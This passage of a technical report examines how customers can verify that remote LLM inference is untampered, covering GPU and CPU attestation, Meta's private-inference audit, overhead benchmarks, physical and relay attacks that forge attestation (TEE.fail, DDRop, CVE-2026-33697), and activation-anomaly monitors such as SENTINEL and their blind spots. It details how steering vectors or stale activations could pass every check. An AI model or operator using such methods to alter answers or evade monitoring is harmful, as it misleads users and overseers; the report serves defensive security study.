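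Gu and colleagues could not fully assess the path that carries activations and weights because it runs through CUDA, whose main components are closed-source. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but had to infer how it used them. They did not use any of these gaps to alter an activation. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information as well.

### Attestation step by step

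The isolation helps a customer only if the customer knows that it is switched on and which program runs inside it. Attestation supplies this evidence in the form of a report, signed by the hardware, stating which software the TEE loaded. For an H100, the procedure has these steps:

1. **Device identity key.** During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
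2. **Firmware measurements.** When the GPU starts, code built permanently into the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. The GPU also hashes its firmware and settings, and these hashes are the measurements. It combines some of them with its secret to make a second key, the attestation key.
3. **Signed report.** The virtual machine asks the GPU for a report, which contains up to 64 measurements and the versions of the firmware and driver. The GPU signs it with the attestation key.
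4. **Certificate check.** The virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
5. **Reference values.** The virtual machine downloads the correct measurements for those versions from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
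6. **Release.** If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready and start sending it work.

Accounts differ on when the GPU and the virtual machine get the session keys that protect data passing between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU and virtual machine agree on keys before the attestation report, but that GPU programs stay blocked until the checks succeed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks. In both accounts, the GPU receives no activations until it passes the checks.

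In Meta's service, the customer relies on the virtual machine to check the GPU. The AMD processor measures the virtual machine as it starts, including its firmware, operating system kernel and first set of files. Those files contain the hash of the next layer of software, which checks the layer after that. One of these layers checks the GPU and shuts the machine down if the check fails. A customer who approves the virtual machine's measurement therefore also approves how it checks its GPU.

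When a phone connects, it sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new key pair, and the processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key. The phone checks the signature against an AMD root key built into the app, then sets up an encrypted session with that public key. Another machine can't take over the session, because only the measured virtual machine has the private key.

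This check consists of a few hashes and signatures, so the hospital workstation from the earlier examples could run it in an instant. It also covers token choice, because the measured program samples the tokens as well as running the layers.

### Three cases that test the evidence

A valid attestation report shows which code a genuine chip of a particular kind loaded. Whether the activations are correct depends on what that code does and on whether anything outside the measurement can affect it.

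An approved program with a bug still passes attestation. Every server that loads it produces the expected measurement, so every customer accepts the wrong answers. The compiler bug that disrupted Claude's token selection in 2025 would have passed. Attestation also doesn't detect an attacker who exploits a bug to take over the program while it runs, because the processor took the measurement at launch. A faulty chip that miscalculates can also produce a valid report.

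Suppose the provider writes a function that adds a steering vector after layer 40, includes it in the serving program and publishes the program's measurement. The attestation report will match that measurement because the machine is running the provider's program, and only somebody who examines the program can find the function. With fingerprints, the provider could steer the answer and then compute clean evidence in a second pass. If the approved program has no steering function, the provider can't do this without breaking the isolation or changing the program, which would change the measurement.

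The third case, a setting changed after the measurement, was possible in Meta's service before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the virtual machine loaded a file of settings called environment variables after the processor had measured the machine. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, tells a program to load extra code when it starts. An insider at Meta could have used it to run malicious code inside the TEE while the attestation remained valid. That code could have copied users' messages and, in principle, altered activations.

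The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the host uses to describe the available hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device to these tables and gained read and write access to all of the virtual machine's memory. Meta now accepts only safe characters in environment variables and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. It also wrote a startup program that checks the ACPI tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

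The Trail of Bits audit found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed, giving a reason for each. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the service at first had no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs. Its attestation also accepted any AMD processor of the right type, including one compromised elsewhere. Trail of Bits expects other services to make the same mistakes, but does not regard them as flaws in the idea of a TEE.

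### Published builds and transparency logs

A measurement is a hash, so it means little to a customer who doesn't know which program produced it. If the provider publishes the source code and a reproducible build process, anyone can compile the code and confirm that it gives the same hash. Researchers can then look for bugs and hidden functions in the program that the servers load.

The provider could still publish a clean program and load a different one for a single customer. The safeguard is a transparency log, a public list of approved measurements that the provider can add to but not delete from. The customer's device won't connect to a machine whose measurement is not in the log, so a special build for one customer would leave a public record.

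Meta submits the hash of each component to a log that Cloudflare keeps. Cloudflare signs every entry, and the phone checks the signatures when it connects. Entries for the basic virtual machine expire after weeks, and those for the language model after months. Meta can also revoke a component using a list that it publishes every three hours.

The log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree, so outsiders have to rely on Cloudflare to ensure that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. A Merkle tree log would let them check this mathematically.

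Meta gives eligible researchers the programs behind the log entries, though it sometimes waits up to about 90 days if a program contains security fixes that other companies have not yet announced. Trail of Bits notes that Meta has made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remains difficult. The log prevents Meta from quietly serving one user an unlogged model, but because Meta keeps the language models and system prompts private, outsiders can't check whether somebody altered the weights before Meta logged them.

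An attacker who wants to change one person's answer also has to get that person's request to a compromised machine. Meta makes this harder by sending connection requests through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay hides the user's IP address while Meta's system picks a server.

### Measured overhead

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, partly funded by Intel, ran Llama-2-7B in confidential and ordinary mode on rented H100s. They also tested two Intel TEEs that use no GPU: TDX, and SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) sent requests to two models at a fixed rate. They switched off Secure Boot, one of the usual protections, so their results describe speed but don't represent a fully secured system.

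Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran several models in turn on one H100, loading each into memory when needed (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*). Asad and Grunseid tested Blackwell B200s, using the same machine with confidential mode on and off for each comparison. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead.

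The table gives the loss as a share of ordinary throughput. Two studies instead reported how much faster ordinary mode was, so their figures are recalculated here and are smaller than the originals.

| Study | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama-2-7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU, Llama 2 models | under 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15% |
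| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, switching between models | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, stock software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, well configured | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, well configured | about 3% |

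NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead on Blackwell. Overhead depends heavily on software and workload, so a provider should still measure its own service. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the first token arrived 22–28% later, and the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40.

CPU-only TEEs can be cheaper than confidential GPUs for small batches. Chrapek and colleagues calculate that generating text with Llama-2-7B on a confidential H100 costs up to twice as much per token as on a CPU when batches are small, and the same at a batch size of 128.

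### Why batch size and GPU traffic matter

The GPU does its arithmetic at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The extra time goes into moving data and commands across protected boundaries.

With stock software, much of the performance loss in confidential mode comes from waiting for newly chosen tokens to be copied from the GPU to the CPU. In ordinary mode, the GPU starts its next pass during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy has to go through the bounce buffer, and the serving program waits for it. Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilization drop from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed almost all of the loss on a single GPU.

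Confidential mode also adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the CPU sends to a B200. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM sent about 185 commands per decoding pass, which accounts for the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds. With eight requests in a batch, a pass took 4.51 milliseconds without confidential mode, so the delay made it 50% longer. A larger batch needs about the same number of commands but takes longer to compute, so the same delay would add only 15% to a pass that took 15 milliseconds. The serving program can also record a series of commands and send them to the GPU as one, which reduces the delay at any batch size.

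The overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, by contrast, grows with the amount of data. Encryption cut the bandwidth of the B200s' links by 10–18%. How much this slows the service depends on the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. With tensor parallelism, they have to combine partial results at every layer. MiniMax-M2.7, which used this method for attention, lost 9.0% of its throughput with 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. Qwen3.5-397B ran without it, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

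Most of this traffic occurs during prefill, so longer answers spread the overhead over more tokens. With eight GPUs and 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers.

Splitting a model by whole layers, as the five workers do, creates far less traffic than tensor parallelism, but confidential mode slows the connections between machines. In the confidential H100 servers that Chrapek and colleagues considered, a GPU can't send data directly to a GPU in another machine. The data must pass through the CPUs at no more than 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, the 16 megabytes of activations for the 1,000-token prompt would take about 5.5 milliseconds to cross each link instead of 0.4.

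## Physical, replay and relay attacks on hardware attestation

A customer who accepts an attestation report assumes that only a genuine chip could have signed it, that the chip's protected memory returns the latest value written to it, and that the machine the report describes is the one receiving the customer's data. The report can't prove any of these. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers broke all three assumptions. An attacker who breaks any one of them may be able to control activations while every check on the customer's side succeeds.

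### A stolen signing key

Every Intel server that supports TDX holds a secret key that certifies the keys the server uses to sign attestation reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) extracted this key from machines that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust.

The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) puts the attack's duration at three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at Ritual, which is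 building a blockchain that uses TEEs, gives about 15 minutes.

The attack works because Intel's server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the encrypted values but can recognise when one recurs. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions during a single signing operation to work out the signing key. Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server version covers up to a terabyte.

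Anyone who holds the signing key can sign a report for any program on any processor. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as UpToDate.

The stolen key also undermines GPU attestation, although the attack takes no key from an NVIDIA chip. An NVIDIA report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is running in confidential mode, and the customer relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that the work runs on that GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. According to SecurityWeek, this lets an attacker run AI workloads without TEE protection. A provider could then add a steering vector after layer 40 and show the customer a valid report for a program with no steering function.

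AMD's Zen 5 server processors hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. An interposer on the memory bus can still read the encrypted data, and researchers used one to extract signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine.

### Memory that returns old values

Freshness is the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. Suppose a program stores a 5 and later replaces it with a 7, but the second write never reaches the memory module. The program then reads the encrypted 5. Encryption alone can't detect that this value is out of date, because it was once genuine at that address and still decrypts without error.

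A processor can provide freshness by keeping a tree of check values over its memory, similar to a Merkle tree, with the root inside the chip, so that an old value no longer matches the root. However, checking the tree takes up bandwidth because each memory access requires several more. *SecDDR* (2022) reports that Intel's SGX limited this protection to 96 megabytes, which would hold the activations of only six 1,000-token prompts in the five-worker example. Products that encrypted all of a server's memory left out the tree. *SecDDR* also described a stale-data attack that manipulates the signals telling a memory module where to write.

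*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits the missing protection on servers with current DDR5 memory. Its interposer makes chosen writes disappear without any error reaching the processor. The parts cost $159, and an attacker can install the board in minutes. The attacker must also control the server's operating system or hypervisor and its BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), but needs no further physical access once the board is in place. The researchers say DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

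On TDX, the researchers interfered with the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach, so that their own virtual machine could reach any physical address. What they could do with this access depended on whether TDX was using its default logical integrity or the stronger, optional cryptographic integrity.

| Result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
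|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's memory | yes | no |
| Switch another virtual machine into debug mode | yes | no |
| Give the attacker's own virtual machine a trusted program's measurement | yes | yes |

Each attempt to switch on debug mode has a 50% chance of success, because the attacker can only write data that decrypts to random noise under the victim's key. The attacker can restore the original data afterwards, and the victim's attestation status doesn't change.

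The cryptographic mode blocks tampering between virtual machines that have different keys. It doesn't prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker changes a record belonging to their own virtual machine and uses that machine's key. The attacker can run a backdoored program and obtain a correctly signed report naming the trusted one. A hospital that checks the report would accept it in either mode.

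DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated the forged reports on Intel's platform.

### Activations in CPU memory and GPU memory

De Meulemeester and colleagues' results show where activations would be at risk, although they did not attack a language model. Suppose worker 3's server, which has eight H100s, uses TDX.

The virtual machine stores the activations it receives from worker 2 in its private memory, on DDR5 modules. If an attacker drops those writes, the program reads whatever was there before, perhaps activations from another patient's prompt. It then encrypts these old values and sends them to the GPU with a valid tag, so every later layer computes correctly on the wrong data.

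The bounce buffer sits on the same kind of memory modules, but a dropped write there would be detected. The connection's protocol counts messages to stop an attacker from resending old data, which the memory itself does not prevent, and those counts would also reveal the missing write.

The interposer can't reach the H100's memory, which is inside the GPU's package and has no slot for a board. This protects the activations, weights and key-value cache on the GPU from dropped writes, but not from someone who takes over the virtual machine. The serving program, the GPU driver and the keys for the connection are all in CPU memory. In TDX's default mode, an attacker who turns on debugging gains an interface that can write as well as read, and could in principle change the program that controls what the GPU computes, without touching the GPU's memory.

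A server that runs the model on its CPU keeps the intermediate activations, including the cached keys and values, on DDR5 modules. A dropped write could leave old keys and values in the cache, where they would affect every later token of the answer.

### A valid report from the wrong machine

An attacker doesn't need to forge an attestation report if they can pass off a genuine one from another machine as their own. In attested TLS, a service adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. The client checks the report while setting up the connection, before sending any data.

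Suppose the hospital wants to reach machine A, which runs the approved program, but an attacker's machine, B, answers instead. The hospital sends a random number so that nobody can reuse an old report. B passes the number to A, receives a new, genuine report that includes it, and forwards the report to the hospital. The signature, measurement and random number are all correct, so the hospital encrypts the patient's record to B.

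One defence is to include the server's public key in the report. B then also needs A's private key to complete the connection. However, the attack still works if that key leaks or somebody outside the protected machine has a copy.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed seven ways of tying a report to a connection, using ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. None of the seven prevented a relay, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers list Meta's service for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Cocos AI as vulnerable. They describe Meta's reports as tied only to the client's random number, whereas the previous section's account also includes a hash of the server's public key. They found both designs vulnerable, but the one with the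 hash only to an attacker who can use the server's private key.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* records the vulnerability in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs, and lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) dates the entry to March 2026 and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, stealing the temporary key takes physical access or an advanced attack that infers secrets from the processor's behaviour. Chuang and colleagues' extraction of signing keys on AMD processors shows that a physical attack is possible on a low budget, though nobody has reported combining their attack with this vulnerability.

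Sardar and colleagues trace the problem to tying the report to a server that the client has not yet authenticated. They recommend sending the report after the handshake that sets up the connection, when the client has authenticated the server and both sides have agreed on encryption keys. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research exposes one faulty way of using attestation and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, a confidential computing company that says its product already avoids the flaw by attesting a machine before provisioning it. Software updates can fix a flaw in a protocol, though not one in a chip's memory encryption, and the service's customers remain exposed until it makes the repair.

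In a pipeline, the same problem arises at every link. If worker 2 accepts a relayed report from worker 3, it sends its activations to an unknown machine, which can then send anything to worker 4 if worker 4 makes the same mistake. More flaws of this kind may follow. Sardar (2026) announced five further vulnerabilities in July, three of them rated 9.1, that were still under confidential disclosure.

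### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD treat interposer attacks as outside their products' security guarantees. Intel (2025) said its earlier out-of-scope statement still applied to TEE.fail, which affects its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption in existing chips with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after sale.

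Intel does repair flaws that software can exploit. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for several TDX vulnerabilities, with an overall severity rating of high. Its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* advertises TDX as part of "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads, which a customer could easily take to include protection against the server's owner.

Excluding physical attacks doesn't rule out forged reports either. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that interferes with the initialization of the table recording who owns each page of memory, so the processor's checks pass although the protection is missing. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports, which breaks the same guarantees as the physical attacks.

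### Large clouds, small hosts and volunteers

How much the exclusion matters depends on who can get near the server. At a large cloud company it is mostly reasonable. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and considers Amazon's and Microsoft's comparable. An outsider is unlikely to get a circuit board into one of their servers, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point to insiders, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access as remaining routes.

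A customer of a large cloud therefore trusts the company's building and staff, even though the point of a TEE is to make this trust unnecessary. The review quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware transparency before leaving for Apple in 2025, as saying that trying to exclude the host from the trusted parties is a bad threat model. In Glaze's view, the real benefit is that forcing a cloud company to disclose customer data becomes too expensive. That benefit concerns secrecy, so it is less useful to a customer worried about altered activations.

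A small host usually has weaker physical defences. Its servers may be in a shared facility, and one technician may have both the administrator's password and the key to the rack, which is all that DDRop requires. Attestation offers little protection against that technician, though it still protects against an intruder who gets in over the network, unless the intruder has a software attack like Mior.

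In a volunteer network, the operator being checked owns the machine and can keep an interposer in it indefinitely. Manufacturers exclude such physical attacks from what attestation protects against, so it doesn't cover the attacker the network wants it to stop. In WireTap, an earlier attack on Intel servers with DDR4 memory, researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret seed that its members share. The WireTap paper recommends that networks not let just anyone join as a trusted node. For the same reason, a volunteer network that verifies activations can't rely on attestation alone.

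### Proof of location

The most practical response is to establish where a machine is, which an ordinary report for a TDX virtual machine doesn't include. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it at home on suitable hardware and get a report that looks the same as one from a Google data centre. The review compared what the large clouds offered in the first half of 2026.

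| Service | Evidence that the cloud company holds the machine | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines | none, though Google was reportedly working on it | a report could come from anywhere |
| Google Confidential Space | token signed by Google | runs containers, not whole virtual machines |
| Microsoft Azure | certificate chain leading to Microsoft | the hardware measures Microsoft's software, not the customer's operating system |
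| AWS Nitro | report signed by Amazon | no memory encryption against an insider with physical access |

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a published standard that would work for any host. The operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier, and the customer checks this statement alongside the attestation report. The tools for this standard had not shipped when the review appeared, but Proof of Cloud, which relies on witnesses to establish that a machine belongs to a cloud operator, was already in use. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that customers accept only listed processors in places known to be secure, and say several blockchain projects are building such checks.

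All of these measures depend on the operator's honesty, since a signature that certifies that a server is in a guarded building doesn't stop a guard or technician from tampering with it. They mainly help a customer tell a large cloud from an attacker's laboratory, and they exclude the home volunteers that an open network wants to include.

### Stronger memory, new keys and second opinions

TDX's cryptographic integrity mode is already available and stops two of the three DDRop results, so a host has good reason to turn it on. Complete protection needs new hardware. *SecDDR* proposed an encrypted check code on each write, which would let the memory module detect a mismatch between the data and address before storing anything. This research design requires changes to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues say that encrypting a terabyte of memory without repeating ciphertexts needs further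 research.

Revocation limits the damage from a stolen key. After a factory reset, an Intel machine gets a new platform identifier, and the old ownership endorsements become invalid. A customer who checks current endorsements would then reject reports forged under the old identity. This works only if the endorsement standard comes into use and somebody discovers the theft, which the forged reports don't reveal. Even then, an attacker who still has access to the machine can extract the new key in the same way.

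Sending the report after the handshake to counter relay attacks requires only new software. Sardar and colleagues list a draft standard for this at the Internet Engineering Task Force. According to SC Media, the task force's working group on the subject is building formal verification into its standards.

A customer can also send the same request to several operators and compare the results. An attacker who has forged one machine's report would then have to corrupt every other operator in the same way to avoid detection. The Ritual engineer points out that adding operators strengthens integrity, because a single honest one is enough to reveal a disagreement, but weakens secrecy, because each operator that sees the prompt could leak it.

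## Flagging unusual activations without a reference run

A verifier can check activations without repeating the inference by keeping a summary of activations it has seen before and flagging new ones that don't fit. This takes a few simple operations per number, which a CPU can handle, whereas sending the request to several operators multiplies the computation. However, passing the check shows only that an activation resembles earlier ones.

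### Ways to describe normal activations

The simplest summary of honest activations is the range of their norms. If honest activations after layer 48 have had norms between 30 and 36, the verifier flags a new activation at that layer with a norm of 50.

A running mean keeps more detail. The verifier stores an average activation m and updates it with each new activation h that it accepts:

m ← βm + (1 − β)h

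With β = 0.9, if an entry has averaged 2.0 and its next value is 3.0, the average moves to 2.1. The verifier then measures how far each new activation is from the average m.

A quantile rule decides which distances are too unusual. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of past distances fall. The verifier flags a distance d if

|d − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

If the three values are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.4 and 1.6. The lower limit would expose a worker who sends the average instead of doing the work.

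A trained classifier replaces these rules with a small neural network, which learns from labelled examples to separate normal activations from abnormal ones.

### Unusual is not the same as incorrect

A verifier that accepts distances between 0.4 and 1.6 can flag correct activations when the input is unusual. For example, if a doctor sends a note in Icelandic, a language that almost no earlier prompts used, the worker could compute every layer correctly and still produce activations at a distance of 2.1.

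The next prompt is in English and concerns a patient with chest pain. The correct activations are at a distance of 1.3. A dishonest worker alters them to change the advice, which reduces the distance to 1.0. The verifier accepts the altered activations, which look more typical than the correct ones.

A worker could also send the activations from another patient's prompt, or a sabotaged memory module could return them. These activations came from an honest run of the right model, so a test for unusual activations is no more likely to flag them now than when they were first produced.

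### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, March 2026) combines a running mean with a quantile rule to protect a model while strangers' machines train it. The model's layers are spread over a pipeline of stages, and several workers hold a copy of each stage and process different data. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages pass on all the activations. They work as follows:

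1. For the first 1,000 training steps, only honest workers take part. The verifier nodes build up a running mean for each stage and record how far honest activations are from it.
2. After that, a verifier node compares each worker's activations with the mean in four ways. It measures the average absolute difference, the squared distance after rescaling both vectors, the share of entries with opposite signs, and the difference between the two sets of values when projected onto random directions.
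3. It applies a quantile rule to each measure, based on the last 100 steps, and adjusts k to keep false alarms at a chosen rate, such as below 1%. Failing on any one measure counts as a violation.
4. It leaves flagged activations out of the mean. It also warns the verifier nodes at later stages, so that they don't blame honest workers who received bad input.
5. If it flags more than half the workers at a stage, it assumes that the training data has changed and clears them all.
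6. It bans a worker after five violations, or at once if a distance is about 100 times over the threshold. A worker who stays clean for 100 steps in a row has one violation removed.

The verifier nodes check gradients, the correction signals that pass back through the layers in training, in the same way.

The main tests used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. The malicious workers sent constants, random numbers, values with flipped signs, values from 100 steps earlier or values with added noise. The researchers scored detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of detected workers who were malicious) with recall (the share of malicious workers detected). For tampering with activations, F1 was between 88% and 100%, and the system usually banned workers after six or seven steps. It missed every worker who flipped the signs of some or all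 gradient entries.

Results were more uneven when the researchers varied the scale and raised the malicious share to 37.5% in most tests:

| Parameters | Workers | Tampering | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 128 | mixed | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 billion | 256 | added noise | 100% | 26% |
| 1.2 billion | 64 | values from 100 steps earlier | 38% | 100% |
| 1.2 billion | 64 | added noise | none detected | 0% |
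| 4 billion | 176 | mixed | 95% | 69% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the missed attacks matter little. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that undetected tampering shifts the trained model by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. In their experiments, undetected attacks usually did little damage. The missed gradient attacks, for example, raised the final loss from 3.82 to at most 3.99, while some detectable attacks raised it above 10 without checks. Training can absorb small errors because it averages over thousands of steps, but that averaging doesn't protect a patient who reads a single answer from an inference pipeline.

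### From training to single requests

Several parts of SENTINEL rely on the training setting. With eight workers at a stage, a verifier node can tell one odd worker from a change that affects them all. A single inference request usually goes to one worker per stage, so the verifier has no other workers to compare it with.

The response to an alarm also comes too late for inference. In training, a verifier node still passes suspicious activations forward, then limits the damage by replacing the gradients with their running mean on the backward pass. Inference has no backward pass, so the customer would already have the wrong answer. Old activations are also harder to spot in a deployed model, whose weights stay fixed. In training, the weights change at every step, which probably helps explain why values from 100 steps earlier stood out.

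In November 2026, Shi and colleagues adapted SENTINEL to single requests and tested it against direct tampering. They kept its four measures and its method of setting thresholds, but gave each token position its own running mean and froze the means during the test. The models answered 90 problems in mathematics, coding and instruction following. One of five workers altered its activations by no more than activations usually differ between two types of GPU.

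| Model | Honest runs rejected | Tampered runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88% | 96% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 71% | 68% |

The check hardly distinguished tampered runs from honest ones on any model, and on Gemma it rejected honest runs slightly more often than tampered ones. The false alarms probably arise because the token at a given position differs from one prompt to the next, so an average for that position does not describe any particular text. This result comes from an adaptation of SENTINEL that its designers did not make, and the tampering was far subtler than most of what they tested.

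### Classifiers trained on bad behaviour

Published detectors with high accuracy often look for something other than tampering. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Hidden State Forensics. For the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer, it averages activations over normal prompts and over abnormal ones, then keeps the parts whose two averages differ most in direction. It keeps between an eighth and a half of the parts, depending on the version.

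A five-layer neural network then classifies each prompt. The full version takes as input the last prompt token's activations from the chosen parts, while the light version takes only the number of entries in each part that exceed a threshold. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three problems and tested them on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 97.43% for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), 82.69% for hallucinations (false statements) and 91.96% for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training).

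The attackers in this study write malicious prompts or poison the training data. The worker's machine computes every activation correctly in all three cases, so a replay would match. The accuracies therefore don't show how well the method would detect a worker who alters activations.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector representing a concept, such as "London", to their activations. On 121 concepts not in the training data, the best model reported 95.5% of the additions and raised no false alarms on clean inputs, while the weakest reported 43.3%.

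The ability did not extend to every kind of vector. The training vectors all came from one extraction method. Gemma 2 9B reported 64–96% of vectors from other methods that pointed in directions similar to the training vectors, but only 1–9% of those that pointed elsewhere, and no random vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa call the result "a geometric detector rather than a generic anomaly detector". An attacker could therefore avoid detection by choosing a direction unlike those of the training vectors.

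The fine-tuning also cut Gemma's score on a school mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%, although a weakened version of the adjustment recovered some of the loss. Detection did not protect the models, since all five that the researchers tested with vectors designed to produce wrong answers gave those answers more often after the fine-tuning.

### The threshold trade-off

Making any of these checks more sensitive catches more tampering but also flags more honest work. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for a norm check in *LingoLoop Attack*. They made small changes to images that caused models to give extremely long, repetitive answers, and the activations had unusually small norms. The check, tested on 50 clean images and 50 altered ones, flagged an answer if the average norm of its activations was more than N standard deviations below the mean for clean images.

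| N | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 58% |
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 56% | 12% |
| 3 | 38% | 4% |

If the norms of clean images followed a bell curve, only about 2% would be more than two standard deviations below the mean, but the check flagged 12% of them. A verifier therefore has to measure the false alarm rate instead of deriving it from a formula. As with Hidden State Forensics, the attack came through the input and the machine computed correctly, so the table shows the trade-off but doesn't measure how well norms reveal altered activations.

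### Most alarms are false when tampering is rare

Suppose somebody tampers with one request in 10,000, and a check flags 95% of tampered requests and 1% of honest ones. In a million requests, the check flags 95 of the 100 tampered ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

In general, if r is the share of requests that somebody has tampered with, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

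rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

If a detector catches 95% of tampered runs and one run in 10,000 is tampered with, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 before half its alarms were real. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. One version of Hidden State Forensics raised no false alarms on 100 honest prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model, but a detector with that result could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

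Blocking every flagged answer would block about 105 honest answers for each tampered one, so the check is more useful for deciding which requests to replay. In the example, the flagged requests number about 10,100, or 1% of the total, and include 95 of the 100 tampered ones. A random 1% sample would include one on average. The replay can still miss tampering that stays within its tolerance.

When tampering is rare, the ratio t/f shows roughly how many times better a check is than random selection. It is 95 in the example and about 5 for the norm check at N = 2. In the tests of SENTINEL on single requests, it was between 0.95 and 1.1, about the same as random selection. The ratio falls if attackers learn the rule and stay within it, so a verifier should replay some unflagged requests too.

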